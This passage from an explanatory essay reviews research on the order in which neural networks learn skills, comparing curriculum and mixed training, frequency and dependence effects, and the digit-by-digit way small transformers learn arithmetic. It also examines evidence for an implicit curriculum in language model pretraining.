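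In the curriculum theorem, the transformer trains on 1-fold questions, then 2-fold, then 4-fold, doubling until it reaches k. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of examples it needs per stage grows like k⁴N⁶, which is about a billion for k = 16 and N = 5. Doubling k multiplies this number by only 16, whereas it squares 5ᵏ.

In the mixed-data theorem, every training step uses questions of all difficulties instead of introducing them in stages. The number of examples needed grows at the same rate as in staged training, so in this model, presenting the easy cases first has no essential advantage over mixing them with harder ones.

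The proof shows that the layers still train in order. An untrained attention layer spreads its attention evenly over all positions, so its output is the same average whatever the input. The gradient for the layer above it is therefore zero. With unlimited data and perfectly trained lower layers, the first training step would change only the bottom layer, the second only the next one, and so on. Layers that have finished training barely change, because their attention is already fixed on the right positions. In practice there are small stray updates, and much of the proof shows that they stay harmless.

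This is sequential learning, in which the network starts learning a skill only after simpler skills are in place. In parallel learning, all skills improve from the start at different speeds. In the theorem, learning is sequential even though the hardest questions are present from the first step, much as the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis proposes for real language models. The sequence may not be obvious in test results. In the mixed-data procedure, the final readout, which turns the network's internal values into answers, trains only after all the attention layers. The loss can't reach zero at any difficulty until the readout is trained, so a researcher who watched for zero loss could miss the order in which the layers formed.

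Wang and colleagues also ran three experiments:

| Network | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, built as in the theorem | Curriculum up to 16-fold | Learned each difficulty after its stage |
| 4 layers, built as in the theorem | Mixture up to 8-fold | Learned 8-fold by the end |
| Standard transformer | Mixture of 1-, 2- and 4-fold | Learned 4-fold |
| Standard transformer | 4-fold only | Failed to learn |

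The last two rows, which form a single experiment, are the most informative because the theorems rest on strong simplifications. In the theorems, k is a power of two and the network consists only of attention layers. The matrices that determine what each layer copies are fixed in advance, and Wang and colleagues show that training would not change them if they started at zero. The trained attention weights start at zero, and each layer learns in one very large step. Each difficulty also has its own readout, so the network does not need to identify a question's difficulty.

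The standard transformer had none of these aids. It had the usual extra components, learned its own input representations and used a common optimizer. Each question simply began with the number of steps required. The training mixture contained 100,000 examples, about a third of them 4-fold. When trained only on 4-fold data, the network failed to learn the task within its training run. This does not show that it never could, but it is consistent with the lower bound, and the failure occurred at only four steps.

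### Removing the teacher without removing the easy material

A similar result holds for parity, the question of whether a set of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. If the answer depends on 16 digits, knowing the parity of 15 of them doesn't help predict it, because the last digit is equally likely to be a zero or a one. K-fold composition has the same property.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained small networks on strings of 64 binary digits. In each of four component tasks, the network had to compute the parity of a different set of four digits. In the composite task, it had to compute the parity of all 16. A few extra digits in the input identified the task, but the network had to learn which of the 64 digits mattered. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four digits out of 64 and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

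When the five tasks appeared in equal proportions, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within two billion examples, usually within 200 million. These networks learned the components first. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within two billion examples, although they saw five times as many examples of it. The components easily meet Chen and colleagues' definition of a prerequisite, because in the runs that succeeded, adding them typically cut the total number of examples needed by a factor of at least ten.

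Michaud and colleagues suggest that the network computes the four small parities in its first hidden layer and combines them in its second. Consistent with that explanation, networks with only one hidden layer learned the composite task in 19 of 40 runs, and learned it more slowly. But these networks still did better than networks trained on the composite task alone, so part of the benefit may not come from combining the components layer by layer. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and note that many narrow systems do not need broad data. For example, a self-driving car does not have to train on a large body of text.

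In *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) propose a general measure of this difficulty called the leap. It is roughly the largest number of new inputs that a network has to learn to use at once. If each binary digit is written as +1 or −1, a product of digits gives their parity. The function x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3, because knowing only one or two of the digits doesn't help predict the answer. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because the network can learn to use one digit at a time. The authors conjecture that with d inputs, training time grows like d to the power of the leap, or d² if the leap is smaller than 2. For d = 64, the first function gives d³, which is about 262,000, and the second gives d², which is about 4,100. They have proved a version of this conjecture only for some functions and for two-layer networks.

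Together, these results show that mixed data can remove the need to present easy examples before hard ones without removing the need for the easy examples themselves. The k-fold transformer could be trained on hard questions from the start, because it learned nothing useful from them until its lower layers were ready. But the data did have to include easy questions. The argument about mixed data is therefore right that a network can learn without a teacher's ordering, but it doesn't follow that the network can learn without the content of the early lessons.

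Easy examples are also less necessary when hard examples include their working. The lower bound assumes that the learner sees only final answers. Wang and colleagues cite work by others showing that a one-layer transformer can learn parity with polynomial resources if it also has to predict the intermediate results. A worked solution to an equation contains its additions, so a model could still learn addition from a corpus with no pages of sums. A corpus of exam answers without working would be closer to the 4-fold data on which the standard transformer failed.

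These results also don't mean that easy examples are enough, because both mixtures included the composite task. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) proves that a model can have perfect accuracy on single steps and still fail on tasks that combine them. In the middle of a long task, a model has to choose and carry out a step among earlier results, which practice on isolated steps may never require.

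### How frequency and dependence each produce an order

In the cases so far, networks learn skills in a particular order because they need one skill to learn another. Networks can also learn unrelated skills in a stable order, simply because some appear in the data more often.

According to the quanta hypothesis, which Eric Michaud, Ziming Liu, Uzay Girit and Max Tegmark proposed in 2023, a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, or quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. Some pieces are useful far more often than others, and the time needed to learn a piece is inversely proportional to how often it is useful. If one piece is useful in 1 per cent of examples and another in 0.01 per cent, the second should take 100 times as long to learn. The average loss can still fall smoothly, because at any moment the network is learning a few pieces out of a great many.

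In its original form, this model has no prerequisites because every piece is independent of the others. Michaud and colleagues now name this as one of its main limitations. The model would still predict that a language model learns addition before algebra if addition is more common in the corpus.

Real pretraining runs offer some support for the idea of separate pieces. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 100 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a token typically stayed flat, dropped over a short stretch of training and then stayed flat again. When they trained the same model with different random seeds, the drop for a given token came at a similar time. However, a token is much smaller than a skill, and either frequency or dependence could explain the consistent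 timing.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two causes in *Physics of Skill Learning*. They start from what they call the Domino effect, in which a network begins to make rapid progress on one skill just as it finishes learning another. In one example, a network learned two unrelated parity tasks, and the second appeared a tenth as often as the first. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, the second task would have taken ten times as long. It took only about twice as long, and the network made most of its progress on the second task after it had finished learning the first.

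The explanation lies in the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Suppose the common task contributes −1.0 to the gradient of some parameter and the rare task contributes +0.1, for a total of −0.9. Plain gradient descent adds the two effects, so the network makes progress on the rare task from the start, at a tenth of the speed. Some optimizers use only the sign of the total and always take steps of the same size, so the common task determines the direction and the rare task has almost no influence. Once the network has learned the common task, that task's contribution falls to zero and the total becomes +0.1. These optimizers then take steps of the same size in the direction that helps the rare task.

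In a simplified model, *Physics of Skill Learning* finds that plain gradient descent delays the rare task in proportion to its rarity. With the sign-based rule, the rare task never takes more than about twice as long, however rare it is. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, falls in between. The same data can therefore lead to roughly parallel learning with one optimizer and sequential learning with another. Such a sequence does not show whether one skill needs the other.

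Dependence can also cause the Domino effect. In another experiment, a network received strings of 32 binary digits and learned three parity tasks that appeared equally often:

- the parity of digits 1 and 2
- the parity of digits 3 and 4
- the parity of digits 1 to 4

The network began to learn the four-digit task just after it had mastered both two-digit tasks. That alone does not prove dependence, because a four-digit parity is harder than a two-digit one and might take longer anyway. So Liu, Liu and colleagues replaced the four-digit task with the parity of digits 5 to 8, which is just as hard but has no components among the other tasks. The network learned this replacement much later, so the two-digit tasks had sped up learning of the original four-digit task, which is facilitation in the sense used earlier.

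They then simulated larger sets of skills with an equation for how fast each one improves:

rate of improvement of skill i = η × Bᵢ × pᵢuᵢ / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + N₀)

Here pᵢ is the frequency of skill i, uᵢ is the share of the skill the network has yet to learn, η is a constant that sets the speed of learning, and N₀ represents wasted effort. The factor Bᵢ is small until the network has learned the skills on which skill i depends. In one simulation, skill 3 depended on skill 2 and skill 2 on skill 1, but skill 3 was the most frequent and skill 1 the least. The network still learned them in the order 1, 2, 3. This shows that dependence can outweigh frequency when it is strong enough. The simulation can't show how strong dependence is in language, because the researchers built the dependence into the equation.

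Other mathematical models assume prerequisites in the same way. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), a network by definition learns a higher skill only after it has learned the lower skills which that skill requires. Such a model may make useful predictions about training, but it isn't evidence that real models have prerequisites, because it assumes them.

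It is an open question whether frequency or hierarchy matters more in language. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) argues that unequal frequencies, together with a network's layers, can make it learn skills in separate stages even when the skills are unrelated. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studies artificial languages in which grammar rules build sentences level by level. For next-token prediction, the frequencies of the rules affected local details of the learning curve but not how fast the loss fell overall. This suggests that hierarchy has a large role, at least in languages designed to be hierarchical.

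If a model can add at an earlier checkpoint than it can do algebra, the reason could be that addition is more frequent in the training data or that algebra depends on addition. Adding more algebra to the data would tell these apart. If frequency produced the order, the model should learn algebra earlier, perhaps before addition. If algebra depends on addition, the extra algebra should help much less until the model can add.

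### What counts as simple for a network

The opposing thesis also relies on simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient training to fit simple patterns first. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) defines a solution as simple if a network can express it with few units, such as artificial neurons or attention heads. A network that starts with very small weights behaves at first as if it had almost no units, and training then brings them into use one or a few at a time.

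The process depends on saddle points, where the loss surface is level but still slopes down in some direction. The best solution with one unit is often a saddle point for a larger network. Training slows near it, and the loss hardly changes until another unit grows large enough to matter. The loss then drops quickly, and training approaches the best solution with two units. This pattern repeats, giving a series of plateaus and drops with a more complex solution after each drop.

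Zhang and colleagues find two reasons why units grow at different times. In linear networks, which only add and scale their inputs, stronger patterns in the data grow faster. If two patterns start at 0.01 and grow exponentially, one at twice the rate of the other, the slower one has reached only 0.1 when the faster one reaches 1. In a simplified form of attention, the difference in timing comes from the random starting weights, because larger units grow disproportionately faster. If growth is proportional to the square of the size, and two units start at 0.02 and 0.01, the second is still below 0.02 when the first reaches 1.

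This order depends on the data and the starting weights. If all the patterns are equally strong, a linear network learns them together. Larger random starting weights shorten the plateaus, and very large ones generally remove the stages. The full analysis of training covers only two-layer networks, although Zhang and colleagues saw similar stages in some deeper ones.

In k-fold composition, the simpler task is also the prerequisite, since a 1-fold question needs fewer layers than a 2-fold question and is part of it. In school subjects, the prerequisite may not be the simpler task for a model. The theory doesn't include the number of units a language model needs to add two long numbers or solve a short equation, so it can't be used to predict which a model will learn first. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) proposes that networks trained on arithmetic first learn whichever correlations between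 question and answer are easiest to pick up, which may not be the ones a teacher would start with.

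## Small transformers that learn arithmetic in an unexpected order

Arithmetic is a convenient place to look for the human order in a model, because the school method for adding large numbers fixes which step comes first. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Xingyu Zhao and three colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison trained small transformers on arithmetic and nothing else. Each network had about 10.6 million parameters and handled numbers one digit at a time, so the researchers could track the error on every digit of the answer throughout training. They set four tasks:

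| Task | Example | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Add four numbers from 0 to 999 | 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740 | 1,000,000 |
| Multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit | 345901 × 8 = 2767208 | 100,000 |
| Compare two four-digit numbers | 5293 > 5241 | 45,000 |
| Sort four numbers of three or four digits | 9312, 4661, 405, 6252 → 405, 4661, 6252, 9312 | 100,000 |

The most relevant result came from addition. The network learned the digits of the answer from highest to lowest, the reverse of the school method, and it could not learn the lower digits when the researchers removed the highest one.

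### Adding from the right and from the left

To add 349, 102, 382 and 907 on paper, a pupil starts at the right:

1. Units: 9 + 2 + 2 + 7 = 20. Write 0 and carry 2.
2. Tens: 4 + 0 + 8 + 0 = 12, and the carried 2 makes 14. Write 4 and carry 1.
3. Hundreds: 3 + 1 + 3 + 9 = 16, and the carried 1 makes 17. Write 7 and carry 1.
4. Thousands: write the carried 1.

Each column depends on the carry from the column to its right, so the thousands digit comes last. A pupil can also start at the left, keeping a running total of 1,600, then 1,720, then 1,740, but then she has to change a 6 to a 7 after writing it down. If she starts at the right, every digit she writes is final and she only has to remember one carry. The usual order therefore depends partly on paper and human memory, not only on the sum itself.

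Zhao and colleagues found that their network learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. It learned the tens after about 25,000 training steps and the units after about 40,000.

Another network, trained on reversed answers so that 1740 became 0471, also learned the thousands digit first and the units last, and it took longer overall. The researchers trained it because the original network had to write the thousands digit before it had written anything that could help with the carries, which might have explained the order. The new network wrote the units digit first and could look back at it when working out the tens. The order also stayed the same when the researchers scrambled the answer digits in other ways, reversed the digits of the input numbers, changed the random seed or used two numbers instead of four. The one exception was a network that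 could read in both directions across everything written so far, which began with the higher digits but later did better on the units than on the tens.

The researchers also measured how far the whole answer was from the correct one. They needed a scale of ±800 to plot the errors between steps 1,000 and 1,800, but only ±100 around step 10,000 and ±20 after step 60,000. They compared the network to an approximation method that first finds the rough size of the answer and then refines it. The shrinking errors may add little to the result for individual digits, because a network that got the first two digits right and picked the last two at random would never be wrong by more than 99.

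### A dependency in the opposite direction

The order in which the network learned the digits does not by itself show that it needed one digit to learn the next. Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the thousands digit in the reversed training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The other three digits stayed correct, and the units digit still came first. The network could have learned that 9 + 2 + 2 + 7 ends in 0 without using the thousands digit. But after hundreds of thousands of steps, it still got about 90 per cent of units digits wrong, the error rate expected from guessing.

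Random digits might have harmed training simply by adding noise. The researchers ruled this out by keeping the correct thousands digit in the data and leaving it out of the loss. The lower digits still stayed near 90 per cent error for 800,000 steps. Their other tests gave a more mixed picture:

| Order of answer digits | Randomized digit | Effect on the other digits |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | Thousands | The network learned none of them |
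| Reversed | Hundreds | It learned the tens poorly and the units not at all |
| Reversed | Tens | It learned the units, hundreds and thousands |
| Reversed | Units | It learned all of them easily |
| Normal | Thousands | It learned none of them |
| Normal | Hundreds | It learned the tens and units, about five times more slowly |

The network therefore has a prerequisite, in the sense that learning one skill facilitates learning another, but the order is the reverse of the human one. Training on the thousands digit makes the units digit learnable, even though computing the units digit doesn't involve the thousands. The Domino effect cannot explain this, because if the network learned the units digit late only because it learned the thousands digit first, removing the thousands digit from training should make it start learning the units digit sooner.

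The network learned to write the tens digit without first learning to write the units digit, which people are taught to do first. The units digits in its training answers were random, but it still learned the tens digits, which depend on the carry from the units column. It must have worked out that carry from the input. The carry and the units digit are separate pieces of information, although the school method produces them together.

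However, the network did not always need to learn one digit before the next. It could learn the units without the tens and, when answers were written in normal order, the tens and units without the hundreds. Only the thousands digit was necessary in both formats.

### Why the highest digit is the easiest to predict

Zhao and colleagues attribute the order to correlations in the training data, which they measure with mutual information. Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, so it is zero when the two are independent.

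In the example above, the hundreds digits add up to 16, so the total is between 1,600 and 1,996 and the thousands digit is 1 whatever the other digits are. The hundreds digits determine the thousands digit in 70 per cent of problems. A network that used only the hundreds digits, and guessed the most likely thousands digit in the remaining problems, would be right about 94 per cent of the time overall. Even one hundreds digit helps, because a 9 makes a large total more likely.

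By contrast, knowing only some of the input units digits doesn't help a learner predict the units digit of the answer. If three of them are 9, 2 and 2 and the fourth is unknown, all ten possible answers remain equally likely. The same was true of parity and k-fold composition. The researchers prove that, in their data, no single input digit has any mutual information with the hundreds, tens or units digit of the answer.

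Given the carry out of a column, a correlation does appear. Suppose the units column carries nothing. Its four digits then add up to at most 9, so if one of them is 9, the other three must be 0 and the answer must end in 9. The thousands digit is the carry out of the hundreds column, so a network that can predict it can use it to help predict the hundreds digit. The researchers suggest that learning each digit gives the network a correlation it can use to learn the digit to its right.

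They support this account by showing that the correlations in the network's predictions rise to match those in the data just as the loss drops. This is weak evidence, because any network that has learned to predict a digit correctly will reproduce that digit's correlations. The experiments that removed a digit are much stronger evidence, because the account predicts that this will make the lower digits harder to learn. But the account doesn't easily explain why the network could sometimes learn the lower digits without the hundreds digit.

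### Where other researchers agree and disagree

The correlation account makes a different prediction from the simpler rule that a network first learns the digits that depend on the fewest inputs. When a network adds four three-digit numbers, the units digit depends on four input digits, the tens on eight, and the hundreds and thousands on all twelve. The simpler rule therefore predicts that the network will learn the units first.

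In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers. The loss fell fastest on the units digit. The network learned columns that needed no carry before columns that did, and had the most trouble when one carry set off another. The researchers conclude that the network learns much as people do.

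This contradicts Zhao and colleagues, whose network learned the highest digit first even when adding two numbers. Their network had six layers and added shorter numbers, and either difference might matter. Depth is probably not the whole explanation, because Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, mostly used transformers with one or two layers. In their addition task, the network also learned to predict the final carry, which is the highest digit, while still failing on the rest of the answer.

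The studies agree more about multiplication. Zhao and colleagues found that their network, when multiplying a long number by a single digit, learned the units digit of the product early and progressed through the other digits from the highest down. Qiu and colleagues saw the same pattern with five-digit numbers. This fits the correlation account, because one factor alone can partly predict the last digit of a product. In 345901 × 8, for example, the 8 guarantees that the last digit is even.

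When both numbers have four digits, the middle digits of the product are the hardest to learn. The units digit depends on one pair of input digits, but a middle digit combines four pairs and large carries. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025), a two-layer network quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest, later learned the third lowest, and never learned the four in between. A 12-layer network failed in the same way. A two-layer network reached 100 per cent accuracy when the researchers first showed it the written working and then gradually removed it.

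The layout of the digits can matter as much as the working. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a network of 4.8 million parameters on the same kind of problem. It answered 1 per cent of problems correctly when the digits were written together and up to 89 per cent when there was a space between them. With the spaces, it learned the outermost digits first and then worked inwards, in the same order for all three random seeds. The spaces may help by giving the network a place to work out the next digit without also having to represent the last one. Teachers would not expect spacing to decide whether a pupil can multiply, but a model's failure on a task may reflect the format more than any missing component skill.

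### Comparing and sorting

The correct procedure for comparing or sorting numbers is a sequence of fallback rules. To compare 5293 with 5241, a person checks the thousands and then the hundreds, finds both equal, and decides on the tens. Zhao and colleagues found that their networks learned most of these rules in parallel, and that the rules sometimes interfered with each other.

The comparison network was tested on pairs of numbers that differ in only one digit, such as 9157 and 1157. It learned early to compare the thousands digits, but got worse at this around step 200, just as it was learning to answer "equal" when digits match. This was presumably because three of the four digits in these pairs match. It later learned to handle both cases.

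The sorting network learned the lengths of the numbers first, then all four digit positions at about the same time. At step 150, it started the answer with the wrong number in 78 per cent of problems like 2774, 524, 996, 875. It put 2774 first because 2 is the smallest leading digit. A person who knew that four-digit numbers are larger than three-digit ones would not do this. The network could already produce numbers of the right lengths, but it did not give length priority over the leading digit.

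Training eventually removed most of these errors, but one kind persisted. Given 1000, 6589, 6682 and 9999, the network sometimes replaced the middle two numbers with 6582 and 6689, swapping their last digits. The researchers call this a mixing error. It was more common when the digits disagreed about which number was larger:

| Test numbers | Second digits | Last digits | Mixing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
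| 1000, 6589, 6682, 9999 | 5 < 6 | 9 > 2 | 6.63% |
| 1000, 6582, 6689, 9999 | 5 < 6 | 2 < 9 | 3.61% |

On ordinary test problems, the network's total error rate was 1.7 per cent. Mixing errors disappeared when the two middle numbers had different third digits, as in 6589 and 6672. The researchers have good evidence that skills learned in parallel can interfere with each other, but the lasting damage appears only in some unusual cases.

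They also link unusual learning orders to poor performance on unfamiliar problems. Their addition results give this little support, even though addition has the clearest reversed order. The four-number network was at least 97 per cent accurate on ordinary problems and about 95 per cent accurate when every column produced the largest possible carry. In *Assign and Add*, small transformers learned to use the same internal module for modular addition, in which totals wrap round like hours on a clock, whether they received the numbers directly or through variables. They could also handle combinations they had not seen in training.

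### Larger models and written working

The reversed order in addition persists in models with up to at least a billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues saw it in networks with 20 million and 100 million parameters. They also continued training Pythia-1B, an open billion-parameter language model already pretrained on ordinary text. It could not solve any of the addition problems beforehand, and it too learned the highest digit first.

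Written working had a larger effect. In one format, the network first grouped the digits by column. For the sum of 349, 102, 382 and 907, it would write:

100(3 + 1 + 3 + 9) + 10(4 + 0 + 8 + 0) + 1(9 + 2 + 2 + 7) = 1740

This cut training from about 60,000 steps to 10,000 but left the order reversed. When the network also had to write the column totals, here 16, 12 and 20, it needed only 1,000 steps. It still learned the thousands digit first, but then learned the other three almost together. The order therefore depends partly on how the training examples present the task, which developers can change.

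The researchers then looked for similar weaknesses in ten open language models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Seven were general models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 in three sizes. The other three, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Mathstral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, specialized in mathematics. The researchers tested the models on 50 word problems based on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, and added one to six quantities to each problem. For example, they added more groups of customers to a problem about a man selling DVDs. All ten models became less accurate as the problems grew longer. Some of their mistakes resembled mixing errors, such as counting a 48 twice or leaving out a harvest of 100 kg of guavas.

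These results are weak evidence about learning order, because the researchers tested the models only after training. Longer sums should also cause more errors under any method, since each added quantity is another chance to make a mistake. The models date from 2024 and are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

### Whether an answer digit is a skill

A more basic difficulty is that the digits of one answer may not be separate skills. Schools teach 3 + 4, then 13 + 4, then sums with a carry, which are different problems. They don't teach the units digits of four-number sums as a topic and then move on to the tens. The 33 levels of addition that Phillips and Kane tested on pupils were also different problems, not parts of one answer. Zhao and colleagues show that a network can reverse the steps of a written procedure, but not that it can learn long sums before short ones.

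Their training data could not have shown this, because it had hardly any short sums. They drew each number at random from 0 to 999, so the chance that all four had a single digit was one in 100 million. A million examples would probably include no such problem, and only about 100 in which every number was below 100. The data was mixed in the sense that nobody arranged it, but it lacked the easy material that is abundant in a pretraining corpus. In the experiments on k-fold composition, a network learned the hard problems only if the mixture included easier ones. Many one-digit sums might likewise give the addition network a direct way to learn the units, and the order might then be closer to the one in schools. Zhao and colleagues suggest a related future experiment, in which a curriculum builds up the component skills before the network has to combine them.

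## The order in which language models acquire skills during pretraining

The addition networks learned from sums alone, whereas a language model in pretraining learns from almost every kind of text. Several teams have tested such models repeatedly during training to see what they learn first. Their results support a fairly stable order across models. Models usually learn simple tasks before the composite tasks built from them, and they learn school mathematics roughly in the order schools teach it. The results are much weaker evidence that a model learns one skill because it has already learned another, since most of this order could also appear if models learned common patterns before rare ones.

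### From "run" to "RUNNING"

The most direct test is the study of the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis by Liu and colleagues. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string of letters, naming a country's capital or translating a word into French, and 38 composite tasks. The nine models they studied came from the OLMo 2, OLMo 3, LLM360 and Pythia families and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Training data differed between the families and also between the two LLM360 models, as Crystal's leaned towards code and Amber's towards ordinary language. They tested each model at about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of training, or from the whole run if it was shorter.

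One composite task turns "run" into "RUNNING". The researchers tested its two components separately, using 179 verbs for the -ing form and the 26 letters of the alphabet for capitalization. The model had to learn each task from examples in its input, without extra training, and only exact matches counted as correct.

The nine models first learned to copy text and to answer simple questions about whom a pronoun refers to. They then learned to change the case of letters, later to change the endings of words, and after that to do tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. Many harder and composite tasks came last. A model that followed this order would capitalize "b", later turn "run" into "running", and later still produce "RUNNING", as the hypothesis predicts.

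However, the scoring makes some composites emerge later. If "RUNNING" takes four tokens, a model with independent errors needs to get each token right about 95 per cent of the time to score 80 per cent on the word. As with the pupil's five-step equations, its score could stay low long after it had begun to improve on individual tokens. The capitalizing test is also easier than the capitalizing step in the composite, because it involves one letter rather than a whole word. So the composite could emerge last even in a model that did not build it from the two components.

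### How far the models agree on the order

To compare two models, Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by emergence time in each and calculated Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. When there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of tasks, d is the difference between a task's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. If two models learn five tasks in the same order except for one swapped pair of neighbours, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

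With a threshold of 80 per cent accuracy, the mean correlation between models' orders of skill acquisition was 0.81 over 45 pairs. (Nine models make only 36 pairs, but the table of correlations includes a tenth, Pythia 2.8B.) The correlations ranged from 0.64, between the smallest and largest models, to 0.93, between OLMo models. Models trained on different data also agreed. For example, the correlations between Amber's order and those of the three OLMo 2 models were between 0.82 and 0.88.

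A correlation of 0.81 means that two models learn roughly one pair of tasks in five in opposite orders, under the standard assumption that their rankings come from jointly normal scores. One model's order therefore helps to predict another's as a whole, but it does not reliably predict the order of any particular pair of skills.

Tasks that a model never learned may also have raised the correlations, because Liu and colleagues tied them all for last place. Suppose two models fail to learn the same 30 tasks out of 100 and learn the other 70 in unrelated orders. Their rank correlation would still be about 0.65, because they agree on which tasks belong at the end. This agreement reflects which tasks are hard, but it provides no information about the order in which models learn the rest.

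The choice of threshold matters even more. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with four definitions of emergence, using 36 pairs of models:

| A task emerges when accuracy first | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| exceeds 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| exceeds 80% and stays there for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| reaches 50% of the model's own best | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
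| reaches 80% of the model's own best | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

The second definition guards against lucky guesses. The test of logical negation, for example, has only 12 true-or-false questions. A model that guesses gets at least seven right, and so exceeds 50 per cent, at about 39 per cent of checkpoints. It exceeds 80 per cent at only 2 per cent of them, and very rarely does so three times in a row. Agreement stayed high under this stricter rule, so luck is probably not the main reason for the agreement.

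Agreement falls sharply under the last two definitions, which use relative thresholds. Liu and colleagues think this is because a weak model can reach a relative threshold without being any good at the task. If a model's best score in translation is 8 per cent, it reaches half of its best at 4 per cent, which could be noise. They argue that an absolute threshold marks the point at which the model's method for a task starts to work.

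The high correlations may also partly reflect a shared ranking of how hard the tasks are, rather than a shared schedule for learning them. Suppose accuracy on every task follows the same rising curve, but levels off at 100 per cent on one task and at 60 per cent on another. A model would reach half of its best accuracy on both tasks at the same checkpoint, but would pass 50 per cent on the first task much earlier. Any two models with these ceilings would have the same absolute order, even though neither had started or finished learning one task before the other.

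The relative results are not all noise, because when the threshold was half of a model's own best accuracy, the order in which the three Pythia models acquired skills still correlated at 0.75 to 0.87 with one another. The correlations among the three OLMo 2 models were only 0.43 to 0.58, and the correlation between Pythia 1.4B and OLMo 2 13B was indistinguishable from zero. An absolute threshold is the right choice for measuring when a model becomes able to do something, but testing whether one skill develops only after another requires looking at the whole learning curve.

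### Composites that emerge before their components

In its strict form, the hypothesis also predicts that a composite never emerges before its components. Of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues counted, 54 fit this prediction and 22, or 29 per cent, contradict it. The composite emerged before one of its components in 19 cases and before both in 3. If a composite and its two components emerged in random order, without ties, the composite would come last in about 25 of the 76 cases and first in about 25. The observed order is far from random, but the exceptions are too common to dismiss as accidents.

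It is unclear what the 76 cases are. The study has only 38 composites, so the count must include some of them more than once, but it is far too small to cover every composite in all nine models. The scoring rule favours the hypothesis, because it counts a composite as emerging "no earlier" than its components even when they emerge at the same checkpoint. Liu and colleagues describe their checkpoints as roughly 20 billion tokens apart, although 20 evenly spaced checkpoints would divide a trillion tokens into steps of 50 billion. At two million tokens per batch, even the shorter gap contains 10,000 updates. A composite could therefore emerge thousands of updates before its component and still count as a success for the hypothesis if both emerged between the same two checkpoints.

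Unlearned composites could distort the count further. Twelve of the 38 end by spelling a word backwards, for example by turning "run" into "gninnur", and the models' scores on these usually stayed at zero throughout training. If Liu and colleagues placed these tasks last here too, each would count as emerging no earlier than its components, although it never emerged. If these tasks also make up the same share of the 76 cases as of the 38 composites, they account for 24 of the 54 successes, which would leave 30 successes against 22 inversions. This is only a rough estimate, because the published count is not broken down by task.

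Some of the inversions are also weaker evidence against a prerequisite order than they appear. In all three cases where a composite preceded both of its components, one component was the task of giving a first letter. The test of that component uses a whole sentence, while the composites use a single word. The composites may have come first only because the sentences were confusing.

Other composites have shortcuts. The easiest way to find the first letter of a reversed word is to take the last letter of the original, which requires no reversing. A model can also often guess the first letter of a French translation by copying the first letter of the English word, as with "table" or "hospital". If it does this before it can translate, it appears to have learned the composite before its component, but this is not a real inversion because the shortcut doesn't require translation.

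Liu and colleagues also report no control for difficulty in their language tasks. Forming plurals could serve as one, because it is about as hard as forming -ing words but is not a component of "RUNNING". If "RUNNING" emerges after plurals as reliably as it emerges after -ing forms, it probably emerges late because it is difficult, not because it depends on -ing forms. The parity experiment in *Physics of Skill Learning* had a control of this kind.

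### Predicting a learning curve from a model's internal state

The third part of the hypothesis concerns the model's internal representations. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers. For each task, Liu and colleagues recorded these numbers just before the model answered and averaged them over the prompts it answered correctly. The resulting average, called a function vector, represents the task. Tasks with similar function vectors also tended to have similar learning curves.

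The researchers used this to predict how accuracy on a composite had changed during training. For each of 26 composites, they estimated the curve from the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar fingerprints. The average R², which measures how closely the predicted curve matched the shape of the real one, was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. The typical error was 7 to 20 percentage points of accuracy. In OLMo 2 7B, the method predicted the curve for translating French into capitalized English almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99, but it did much worse for translating English into capitalized French, with an R² of 0.51.

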